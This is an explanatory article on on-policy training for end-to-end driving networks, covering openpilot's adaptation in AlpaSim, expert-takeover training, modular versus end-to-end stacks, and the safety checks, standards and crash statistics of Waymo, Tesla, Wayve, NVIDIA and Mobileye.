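Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system used on real roads. It keeps the car in its lane and follows the car ahead, but it has no route input and can't turn at junctions. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot's network to AlpaSim and took third place in the same competition, ahead of most entries built on much larger models. They froze the image network, which holds most of the parameters, and trained about 5% of the total.

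The first stage added inputs for the route and the car's recent motion and trained on human recordings, including some seen from shifted positions. Five rounds of on-policy driving followed. In most rounds, a simple rule with access to the map produced the label by drawing a smooth curve from the car's position back to the human's place in the lane over two to three seconds. The rule gave no label if the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, or if no such curve was gentle enough. In the other rounds, the network had no target path and was only penalised for planning within 0.3 metres of a road edge or another vehicle.

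Neither kind of training ever told the network to slow down. Speed came from a hand-written layer between the network and the controller, which kept the shape of the planned path and chose the target speed

$$v^* = \min(v_{\text{set}},\; v_{\text{curve}},\; v_{\text{lead}}).$$

Here $v_{\text{set}}$ comes from the car's initial speed and the plan, $v_{\text{curve}}$ limits the speed in bends, and $v_{\text{lead}}$ comes from openpilot's usual rule for following another car. That rule uses a decoded output, the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead.

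Gao and colleagues tested the network on 433 scenes it had not trained on. They counted the scenes that scored zero and sorted them by cause.

| Scenes scoring zero, of 433 | Left road or route | At-fault front collision | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openpilot as released | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After on-policy training | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
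| On-policy, without the lead-vehicle rule | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the driving score rose from 0.377 to 0.766 and then to 0.907. The recordings don't account for all of the first gain, because the network was also given a route input at that step, and a car that doesn't know where to turn will leave its route however well it drives. The second gain is easier to attribute to on-policy training, which cut failures to stay on the road or route from 56 to 16 but left front collisions unchanged. This is what one would expect from labels that corrected only the path. Gao and colleagues say they did not test whether a network can learn to brake this way.

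Without the lead-vehicle rule, front collisions rose from 15 to 76. The network's own plan was therefore a poor guide to following distance, even though it estimated the vehicle ahead well enough for a rule to prevent most of the crashes. NeuroNCAP's braking rule showed the same gap between perception and planning in UniAD and VAD. The size of the effect is a little uncertain because some of the 61 extra collisions may come from state shift that the removal created. Removing the rule also changed the car's speeds, and the network had driven with the speed layer in place in four of its five rounds of on-policy practice.

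The rule also accounts for Lao Siji's advantage over the strongest rival tested, py123d_garage, a TransFuser model that the competition's organisers had trained in AlpaSim. The rival scored 0.774. Lao Siji scored about the same, 0.785, when its plan went straight to the controller, and 0.908 with the full speed layer. The rule could not be added to the rival network, which has no lead-vehicle output.

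Gao and colleagues had to protect the network's lead-vehicle estimate during training. The part that produces this estimate was frozen, but its input came from layers that on-policy training was changing, which is interface shift inside one network. They therefore penalized any output other than the plan for moving away from what the original openpilot would have produced. They tested removing this penalty only on a small part of the data, where removal made no measurable difference, so the penalty's effect on the full dataset is unknown.

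The other ablations each removed one thing, mostly from the final training run. A difference below about 0.02, or 0.034 for a single run, could be due to chance.

| What Gao and colleagues removed or changed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Self-correction labels on the network's own states | −0.117 |
| Human recordings seen from shifted positions | −0.063 |
| Memory of the route already received | −0.042 |
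| Lead-vehicle rule | −0.150 |
| Speed layer's timing, using the plan's own speeds | −0.116 |
| Whole speed layer, plan sent straight to the controller | −0.122 |
| States without a target path | −0.008 |

Removing only the self-correction labels returned the failures to roughly the pattern of the network trained on recordings alone. The states without a target path improved an earlier version, which had no self-correction labels, by 0.111, though they appeared to add nothing to the final recipe. Switching off the clearance penalty in those states removed most of the earlier gain. Visiting new states helps only if the training signal depends on what the car did there.

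The shifted recordings mattered even though the training data already included on-policy drives. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shifted recordings cover positions around every recorded frame, whereas on-policy drives cover only the places where an earlier version of the network went. Most of the on-policy gain came in the first two rounds, and the last three together added 0.027.

More imitation made the driving worse here too. In an earlier version of the recipe, training the network to copy the human drivers in the AlpaSim training scenes lowered its score by 0.071. Longer training on human recordings gave the lowest path error in its group but also the most additional at-fault failures.

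Some of the remaining collisions also seem to result from the training method. Networks from three training runs had 44 front collisions in total, largely with crossing traffic or with standing vehicles in right turns. For 35 of these, the researchers knew when the human driver had been at the same place, and in 31 of those the network got there earlier, typically by two seconds. The training labels could speed the car up but never slow it down, which may be part of the reason.

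### How much of the failure belongs to the simulator

Gao and colleagues also ran four end-to-end networks in AlpaSim with their released weights. UniAD scored 0.119 and got zero on 349 of the 433 scenes. DrivoR, a planner that proposes many paths and picks the one it rates highest, scored 0.349 despite scoring 93.7 out of 100 on the open-loop NAVSIM test. Lao Siji scored lower than DrivoR on NAVSIM, at 88.5, but higher in AlpaSim, where the car's own plans determine the states it reaches.

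The low scores may not be due to state shift, because these networks had trained on other cars' cameras, in other places, and on real images. Gao and colleagues resampled AlpaSim's images to match each network's training cameras, and still say that the scores reflect the unfamiliar setting as much as the planner. That effect can be large. LTFv6's path error on recorded positions, where state shift plays no part, fell from 4.34 to 0.60 metres after it trained on scenes of that kind.

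Retraining a network on the simulator's own images rules out unfamiliar images as the cause of its failures. *DriveE2E* did this in a CARLA copy of 15 real junctions. UniAD completed 47% of scenes without an infraction and VAD 35%, although VAD had the smaller path error (0.89 metres against 1.08). *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also retrained UniAD on the benchmark's images. UniAD's path error there was only 0.73 metres, but it completed 9.5% of the routes. These routes are short, about 150 metres, and each contains one staged difficulty such as a cut-in, so the low rate reflects hard interactions as well as accumulated drift. Familiar images improve a network's chances, but path error is still not a reliable guide to how it will drive.

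Networks trained on a simulator's rendered images may also have an advantage when tested in that simulator. Lao Siji had not trained on HUGSIM, the other simulator built from real driving logs. It scored 0.460 there, up from 0.182 for the released openpilot, so a good part of what it learned in AlpaSim carried over. But WA-JEPA, a planner with no closed-loop training, scored 0.461 on HUGSIM and only 0.331 in AlpaSim, so some of Lao Siji's advantage in AlpaSim must come from having trained there. Better steering doesn't explain all of the HUGSIM gain, because the released openpilot often slowed to a halt and covered only 22% of its routes on average.

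Replayed traffic also distorts the results because it doesn't react to the car the network is driving. If that car waits at a stop line exactly as long as the human did but pulls away a little late, it can be hit by a vehicle that drives on as if the car had already gone. When Gao and colleagues gave the network the human's exact stopping times, its score did not measurably improve. AlpaSim also doesn't score red lights. A network can therefore lose points for sensible caution and keep them after running a light, so the simulator tests steering better than it tests interaction with other road users.

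Gao and colleagues chose their recipe, rules and submitted version using the 433 scenes, so 0.907 is probably somewhat too high. Their third place on the competition's private scenes is the independent check.

### Better experts and better teachers

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) started from SimLingo, a camera-based network that imitates PDM-Lite, a rule-based CARLA expert. Collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failed Bench2Drive routes. When SimLingo drove itself, it was often within two seconds of a collision, but its training data contained very few such moments.

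One remedy is to let the expert take over when the network is about to crash, and to train the network on what the expert does. Zhong and colleagues found that in about 30% of the states before a collision, the expert's advice would not have prevented the crash. The expert, PDM-Lite, mostly responds to danger by braking along its fixed route, and sometimes it is too late to brake. They changed the expert in three ways. It could now also swerve, and each candidate manoeuvre was tested in a short simulation before the expert used it. It took over near the last moment when a crash could still be avoided, so that the network first reached dangerous states on its own. It could react only to road users within the network's field of view, as in *LEAD*.

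Retraining SimLingo on about 51,000 new samples mixed with the old data raised its driving score from 85.1 to 90.3 on Bench2Drive and from 22 to 44 on the long routes of Longest6 v2. On Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unfamiliar situations, it successfully completed 66% of the routes, up from 55%, but its driving score on that benchmark's familiar routes fell from 82.6 to 80.2. The gain on the long routes matters most, because errors have the most time to compound there. Even so, *LEAD* reached 62 on Longest6 v2 without on-policy training, using a different network and better demonstrations. Recovery data can also help when it doesn't come from the network's own mistakes. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, DrivoR scored 35.7 on HUGSIM after plain imitation, 38.1 with ready-made recovery data added and 38.5 after on-policy training.

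The new expert drove worse than PDM-Lite, scoring 55 against 73 on Longest6 v2, but it was a better teacher. SimLingo reached only 87.9 on Bench2Drive with PDM-Lite as the teacher and the usual takeover rules. Da Col and colleagues found a similar pattern among teachers in PufferDrive. Two teachers with a memory of earlier moments had higher scene scores than the memoryless teacher, but their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as the teachers did, compared with 90% for the memoryless teacher. A student that receives one labelled state at a time can't reproduce decisions that depend on the teacher's memory.

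Reinforcement learning replaces the teacher with a reward for progress and a penalty for crashes, but it needs far more driving. In PufferDrive, where both methods could run to completion, Da Col and colleagues needed 6,800 drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score with on-policy labels and 6.2 million with reinforcement learning. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports a similar ratio, about 3,000 to 1, for a small network that drives from simple drawn images. The reinforcement learning planner did end up ahead in one respect, driving 3.47 km between infractions, against 2.86 km for the imitator and 3.17 km for the teacher. A planner that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to outperform it.

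Published results for camera-based networks in 2026 don't yet settle which method is better, because each starts from a different network. On Bench2Drive, MindDrive, which used reinforcement learning in the simulator, scored 78.0. TakeVLA, which combined expert takeovers with reinforcement learning, scored 89.7, close to RoG-DAgger. Many other papers train with reinforcement learning but test on NAVSIM. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a common choice is to use the NAVSIM score itself as the reward, and NAVSIM scores are now so close that small differences mean little. EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score in that survey's table, 94.9, but scored 65.0 on Bench2Drive. AutoVLA scored lower on NAVSIM, 89.1, but higher on Bench2Drive, 78.8. Optimising a score on recorded positions evidently doesn't teach a network how to drive from other positions.

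### Whether a modular stack would gain as much

State shift comes from letting the car drive, so it affects modular planners too, and there is good evidence that on-policy training helps them. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that takes the true positions of lanes and road users as input and scores 4,096 candidate paths. The planner got 60.7 out of 100 on 272 hard scenarios rebuilt from recorded traffic. More training on the human drives from those scenarios brought its result to 60.8. Five rounds of on-policy training brought it to 83.5, close to the 86.0 of the recorded human drives.

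The labels came from a rule-based program instead of an expert. At each state leading up to a crash or near miss, the program looked for candidate paths that were still safe and discarded the state if there were none. It relied on the human's recorded path when the car was within about a metre of it and ignored that path when the car was far away. With labels that always led back to the human path, the planner's score reached 67.3 and then fell to 63.6 over further rounds. With the program's labels but no memory of earlier corrections, the score also fell in the fifth round, from 79.5 to 76.2.

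The planner scored 83.5 in the scenarios it had practised, which shows that it can correct its mistakes in known places. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, which they had not done in training, the score still rose from 65.3 to 78.4. Da Col and colleagues tested a planner on 10,000 scenes it had not trained on. With true positions as input, it scored 68.2 after behaviour cloning and 93.0 after on-policy training.

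None of these planners had to cope with perception errors. Roach, which had also trained on its own driving, collapsed on predicted maps, which suggests they could fail too. On-policy training with true positions removes the planner's state shift but not the interface shift. To address both, engineers would have to run the real perception modules in the loop and train the planner on their output in the states the car reaches. A modular stack allows this, but the simulator would again have to render images, so the planner could no longer train with so little compute.

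The gains don't require joint training of perception and planning either. OPTED and Lao Siji both froze the image network and trained only the later layers, which is close to how engineers would retrain the planner of a modular stack. However, the frozen networks passed learned features to those layers, and a planner that receives only boxes might have less information when the car is at an odd angle and another vehicle is half out of view.

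*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* went further in the modular direction. It trained a network on-policy in a simulator that draws cars as plain boxes, with the same network controlling every car. It then froze the planning layers and retrained only perception, so that a real photograph produced the same features as a box drawing of the same scene. The resulting network scored 33.2 on HUGSIM, against 18.6 when the simulator stage used behaviour cloning. Without the requirement to match features, the score fell to 18.5, and when the planning layers were also allowed to change, it fell to 15.8. The planner kept its on-policy skills because perception had a fixed target, as it would in a modular stack, although here the target was a set of learned features that people can't interpret.

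No experiment has yet trained a modular stack and an end-to-end network on-policy in the same way, with the same images and labels. The existing evidence suggests that on-policy training would make both much better at steering back from their own mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much the learned features add.

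## Which intermediate checks production systems keep

Tesla, Waymo, Wayve, NVIDIA and Mobileye have had to choose their safety checks without any experiment that compares modular stacks and end-to-end networks on equal terms. Their public documents describe their systems' readable outputs in fair detail, but give much less detail about what the car does when one of those outputs contradicts the plan.

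### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo uses a separate validation layer to check the path its driving model produces before the car follows it. According to Waymo's December 2025 description, two parts of the model process sensor data. One combines data from cameras, lidar and radar to produce objects, semantic attributes and learned features. The other is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, and it interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lanes are physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both parts to produce forecasts, a map, the car's path and signals for validating that path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the validation layer as an AI-based system that tests every path against physical limits and traffic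 laws and acts as a "hard backstop".

Waymo's planner receives both human-readable objects and learned features. One advantage of the objects, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, is that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the sensor module found it all. But that check doesn't constrain the learned features, and Waymo doesn't say in its posts how much the plan depends on each input.

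Tesla's network has no separate perception stage. Elluswamy said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that engineers can prompt it for occupied space, other vehicles, traffic lights, signs, road edges or an explanation in plain language, but that only the control actions matter in the car. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* he compared these outputs to reasoning traces. If the car acts wrongly, engineers can look for the step that failed, and he thinks this allows guarantees about rare situations. That claim is too strong, because the plan need not depend on these outputs. He did not say in either talk whether a separate component can veto the plan.

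Wayve also promotes a single network. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's architecture must stay end-to-end, be "functionally safe" (safe against hardware and software faults), and support a safety case based on behaviour. According to Understanding AI, one of Wayve's diagrams includes a "safety expert sub-system" that has not been publicly explained. In production, other companies put their own safety systems beside Wayve's network. Qualcomm (2026) offers carmakers the network together with its Active Safety software, but hasn't specified which one takes priority when their outputs conflict.

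NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs two complete stacks. One is end-to-end and uses Alpamayo, a model that turns video into reasoning and driving actions. The other is safety-certified and has its own perception and planning.

Mobileye argued in a 2023 post for explicit perception, which it defined as a factual description of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and for keeping planning as a separate step. Its formal safety rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), date from 2017. The Mobileye row in the table is based on these older documents, so the company's newest products may differ.

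| Company | What the planner receives | Readable outputs | Separate check on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Learned features, objects and semantic attributes | Objects, semantic attributes, road elements | Validation layer checks every path; its full inputs and intervention rate undisclosed |
| Tesla | Features inside one network | Occupancy, vehicles, lights, signs, road edges, text | Two copies of the network cross-check each other; any other veto undisclosed in the two talks |
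| Wayve | Features inside one network | Not specified by Kendall | "Safety expert sub-system" of unexplained function; partners add their own safety software |
| NVIDIA | Features inside one network in one stack, separate perception in the other | Reasoning text; the conventional stack's perception | Conventional stack supplies guardrails; exact rule for choosing a path not specified |
| Mobileye (2017–2023) | Explicit description of the scene | Lanes, vehicles, pedestrians | RSS limits on the plan |

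### Rules that read the network's own detections

The check that needs the least extra computation is a hand-written rule applied to outputs the network has already decoded. For example, Openpilot's rule for following the car ahead prevented most of the front collisions its network would otherwise have caused. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (Lan and Hao, 2024) describes a planner from the robotaxi company Motional that applies rules earlier. It generates a varied set of paths, removes the unsafe ones with a simple, readable filter, and lets a learned model choose among the rest. The car needs a fallback in case the filter rejects every path.

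A braking rule that reads the network's detections shares the network's detection errors. Suppose a car meets 10,000 stationary vehicles in its lane. The network misses 10 of them, and the planner ignores 90 of those the network detected. Without the rule, the car crashes 100 times. A perfect rule prevents the 90 crashes with detected vehicles but not the 10 with missed ones. Retraining the planner so that it ignores only 45 detected vehicles would reduce crashes to 55 without the rule, but a car with the rule would still crash 10 times.

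The rule therefore catches state shift when the plan is wrong but the detections are right, for example when a car has drifted towards the lane line and the network still reports the line's position correctly. It doesn't catch interface shift caused by a wrong detection, because the planner and the rule receive the same error. It also fails when the car's unfamiliar position makes the detections wrong, as happened with LaneNet near the edge of the road.

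The rule can also suffer an interface shift of its own. If engineers set it to ignore objects with a confidence below 0.5, and a retrained network gives the same distant motorcycle 0.45 instead of 0.6, the rule stops responding to motorcycles at that distance, even though the network is no worse at finding them. Lao Siji was trained with a penalty that kept its decoded outputs close to openpilot's, which guards against this kind of change.

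Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the layer seems to get at least some of its evidence from the model it checks, because the decoder that plans the path also produces the signals for validating it. Such a layer can reject a plan and still rely on the same wrong estimates of where other vehicles are. The layer may also read the sensors directly, which would make it a much stronger check. Waymo says the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI, so it is partly learned and engineers have to validate it as well as the driver, although the limits it enforces are explicit.

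### A second way of seeing the road

An independent perception channel can catch the 10 vehicles that the network missed. Nissan's Next-generation ProPILOT, which Nissan plans to launch in Japan in the 2027 financial year, may become an example. Wayve's software drives using 11 cameras, and the car also carries five radars and a lidar that belongs to Nissan's "Ground Truth Perception". Nissan says the lidar detects objects farther away than cameras can, which helps at high speed and at night, but it hasn't said whether the lidar system can override Wayve's plan.

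A second channel helps less when it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose the cameras miss one in 10,000 dangerous obstacles and the lidar misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million encounters. But if heavy spray blinds both once in 100,000 encounters, the car misses obstacles at least 100 times that often.

Designers also have to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. Suppose the cameras raise a false alarm every 5,000 kilometres and the lidar every 1,000. If either can trigger braking, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 830 kilometres, which annoys passengers and risks a rear-end collision. If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the car misses about 11 obstacles in 10,000, more than with the cameras alone.

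To compare the channels, engineers need a common format, such as boxes with positions and times, and this brings back a module interface. If the camera image and the lidar scan are captured a tenth of a second apart, an obstacle closing at 30 metres per second gets 3 metres nearer between them. A comparison that treats boxes more than 2 metres apart as different objects would then report a false conflict. However, boxes in metres let engineers write a contract for the second channel even if they can't write one for the main network.

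Such a channel can reveal interface shift inside the main system, because its errors have a different source. It can also reveal state shift if it still works when the car is in an unfamiliar position. A laser measures distance the same way wherever the car is, but the software that groups the measurements into objects may have learned from ordinary driving.

Extra sensors do not by themselves provide an extra channel. Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the system's perception was far better in training with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Waymo feeds all three into one encoder, though, so a fault there can affect all of the encoder's output. Tesla guards against computer failure by giving each car two computers, with redundant power, communication and sensor inputs, that each run a copy of the network. If one fails, the other can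 drive. But if both copies learned from the same recordings and receive the same images, they will tend to make the same mistake in an unfamiliar scene, so their agreement gives little reassurance about either shift.

### RSS and the safe distance

Mobileye's RSS defines what a car must do to avoid causing a collision, whatever method it uses to plan. Its best-known rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the one in front. Assume that the front car may suddenly brake as hard as $b_f$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ in the meantime, and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The gap has to be at least

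$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared, the safe distance is $10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25$, or about 40.4 metres. If the gap is smaller, RSS requires the rear car to brake until the gap is safe again.

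This is a contract of the kind safety engineers want, and it suits state shift well. The rule uses only the present speeds and gap, so it doesn't matter whether any human driver was ever in that position. A network that has crept up to 35 metres through a series of small errors has to brake, just as it would if another driver had cut in. (The distance rule doesn't apply to a car drifting off an empty road, which needs a different limit.)

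The RSS guarantee depends on the measurements. If perception overestimates the gap by 10%, the car begins to respond at a true distance of 36.7 metres instead of 40.4. This usually does not cause a collision, because a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs only 29.4 metres. But the proof no longer covers the intended worst case. RSS is therefore as vulnerable to interface shift as any other rule that uses detections, unless it gets its distances from an independent channel.

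The safe gap also depends on assumptions about the road and other drivers. On a wet surface that halves both braking figures, the safe gap grows from 40.4 to 70.5 metres, so a car that still uses the dry values follows far too closely. If the car uses cautious values in all conditions, other drivers will keep moving into the 70-metre gap and the car will keep braking to restore it.

### A conventional stack alongside the network

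NVIDIA's arrangement goes into production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving, and a parallel conventional stack adds redundancy and guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. The fullest account of how the car chooses between the stacks is second-hand. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq says is usually the end-to-end network's.

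A second planner can catch errors that a detection rule misses, because it proposes an alternative action. A rule that can only brake is little use against an oncoming vehicle, but a complete second stack might already have a path around the vehicle. That stack can also keep working through an interface shift inside the network, because it has its own perception and its planner was not trained on the network's features.

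The evaluator can choose the wrong path if the detections it uses miss an obstacle. Suppose a mattress is lying on the motorway. The conventional detector has no class for it and reports an empty lane, while the network has learned from human drivers to steer around such things. The network's path swerves and the conventional stack's path goes straight. If the evaluator judges both against the conventional stack's detections, both look safe and the straight one looks more comfortable, so it sends the car into the mattress. Judging both against the network's own detections would avoid this crash, but the evaluator would then share the network's errors.

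Switching between planners can also create a path that neither planned. If the network plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the conventional stack plans to pass it on the right, a car that alternates between them heads for the obstacle. The evaluator needs some bias against switching, but too much delays a veto that the car needs immediately.

State shift also affects the backup, the conventional stack. It takes over from wherever the network has brought the car, perhaps at an odd angle and too fast. If the system usually chooses the network's path, the backup rarely drives from such positions. Engineers can make up for this in simulation by starting the backup from states in which the network failed.

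Kendall's objection that hybrids can combine the worst of both approaches has some merit here. But he was criticising attempts to blend a rule-based driver with a learned one, whereas the Wayve product, as Qualcomm describes it, is closer to a learned driver with separate safety software running beside it.

### The person in the driver's seat

Many of the end-to-end systems now on sale rely on a human as the final check. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla's driving software was available in 1.3 million vehicles. In the supervised version, the car performs the whole driving task while the driver watches and stays ready to take over (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). Nissan's new system will also require supervision. In London, Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 with a licensed, legally responsible driver in every car (The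 Next Web, *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*). Britain has a separate permit for driverless services, but no company in London had finished the permit's first stage.

An attentive driver perceives and plans independently of the system, and so can catch either kind of shift, but needs time to react. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to notice a bad plan and respond.

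Supervision also hides evidence about state shift. When a driver corrects a small drift, the car never reaches the state that the next few errors would have caused, so the log contains the beginning of the failure but not its consequences. Waymo similarly argues that full autonomy reveals situations that humans might "unconsciously smooth over". Tesla has now removed the person from its unsupervised robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, so it matters more what else can override the network.

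### Checks before release

Some of the protection against state shift comes before a new version reaches the road. Waymo trains its driving system by reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator. It also says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven data. An automated critic flags poor driving in the driverless miles, engineers generate better alternatives for training, and the simulator tests the result. This is on-policy training in a broad sense, because the examples come from states that Waymo's own system reached.

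Tesla replays old failures to test newer versions of its driving software. In one of Elluswamy's examples, an earlier version drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. Tesla recreated the scene with a neural network that generates camera images in response to the car's actions, and a newer version gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also change a recorded scene so that another vehicle cuts in front of the car.

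These tests also share errors with the driving network. Tesla trains its simulator on the same kind of data as its driving network, so a situation missing from the data may be missing from both. Waymo's driver, simulator and critic all come from the same foundation model. Waymo says the driver would risk "grading its own homework" without a strong critic, but a critic built from the same model may have some of the driver's blind spots. Independent human review of a sample of the critic's decisions would show how many blind spots they share.

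### What standards and regulators ask for

Safety standards mostly call for an argument about the whole vehicle, but they also cover its parts. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard doesn't prescribe an architecture, but the safety case should cover perception, prediction, planning and machine learning. A company with a single network still has to show that the car perceives well enough, even if the network has no perception module to test.

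UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets requirements for behaviour. When another car cuts in, for example, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds the closing speed divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. At 10 metres per second, that is about 1.2 seconds. A tester can apply this rule without knowing how the software works. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to document the system's units, their functions and the signals between them, but a company can describe a learned vector as a signal without giving it a physical meaning. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, drafted by its working parties for adoption in 2026, combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, physical tests and reporting after sale. The EU framework that Eriksson examined also assesses overall behaviour.

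Under US rules, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates suspected defects afterwards. In October 2024, the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It examined whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond to it. A year later, the agency opened another investigation after reports of Teslas running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Both investigations began with the vehicles' behavior, but the first also concerned perception. Decoding a pedestrian from Tesla's network wouldn't fully settle the perception question, because the plan may not have used that information.

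This leaves developers free to meet the rules without a readable interface, though some engineers doubt this will be easy. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an engineering consultant with a background in safety cases, was impressed by a test drive in one of Wayve's cars but expects end-to-end systems to face their hardest questions over safety arguments and UN rules. He says conventional stacks also had trouble here, because each new region or vehicle forced engineers to redo part of the safety case.

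Ullrich and colleagues write that in highly automated cars, either the AI components must never make an error or a monitor must detect the errors and prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can promise error-free components, so in practice a safety case will need some kind of monitor, whether or not the rules mention one. Waymo (2025) has published the criteria it uses to decide whether its system is ready to deploy, which helps outsiders judge its argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

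### Why crash rates don't settle it

Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. In August 2026, after more than 200 million miles, Waymo said, based on its safety data, that its cars were making roads safer in the cities it serves, but it gave no crash rate. Elluswamy says drivers using Tesla's software are twice as safe as those driving manually with active safety features, based on more than 10 billion miles.

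These figures are evidence that the complete services can be safer than the human driving they replace or assist, but they don't show which architecture copes better with closed-loop shift. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar, detailed maps, restricted operating areas and a validation layer. Tesla's use cameras, and nearly all of the miles in its comparison have a human supervisor. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe many of these differences and estimate that the hardware on Waymo's cars costs ten times as much as Tesla's. Waymo also trains its model end to end, so comparing the two companies doesn't compare modular with end-to-end driving.

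A driving system can look safer than human drivers just because people use it on safer roads. Suppose that both have 4 crashes per million miles in cities and 1 on motorways. If people drive half their manual miles in cities, their overall rate is 2.5. If only 20% of the system's miles are in cities, its rate is 1.6, and it looks about a third safer. Elluswamy says Tesla's advantage holds on city roads and motorways separately, which would account for road type but not for differences in weather, in when drivers choose to engage the system, or in the human's corrections.

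A fair test would compare the software with and without an intermediate check in the same cars, on the same routes, with the same supervision. Suppose the version with the check has a serious crash every 10 million miles, and removing the check would raise that rate by half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each fleet would need to drive roughly 800 million miles. Few companies could do that, and none should keep running a version that long once they suspect it is worse. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

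Engineers could collect records of the checks much faster than records of crashes. For each path that a validation layer rejects, they could work out afterwards whether the detections were wrong, whether the plan ignored correct detections, and whether the car's own earlier errors had put it in that position. Waymo's posts give no count of rejected paths, and Elluswamy did not say how often Tesla's two computers disagree.
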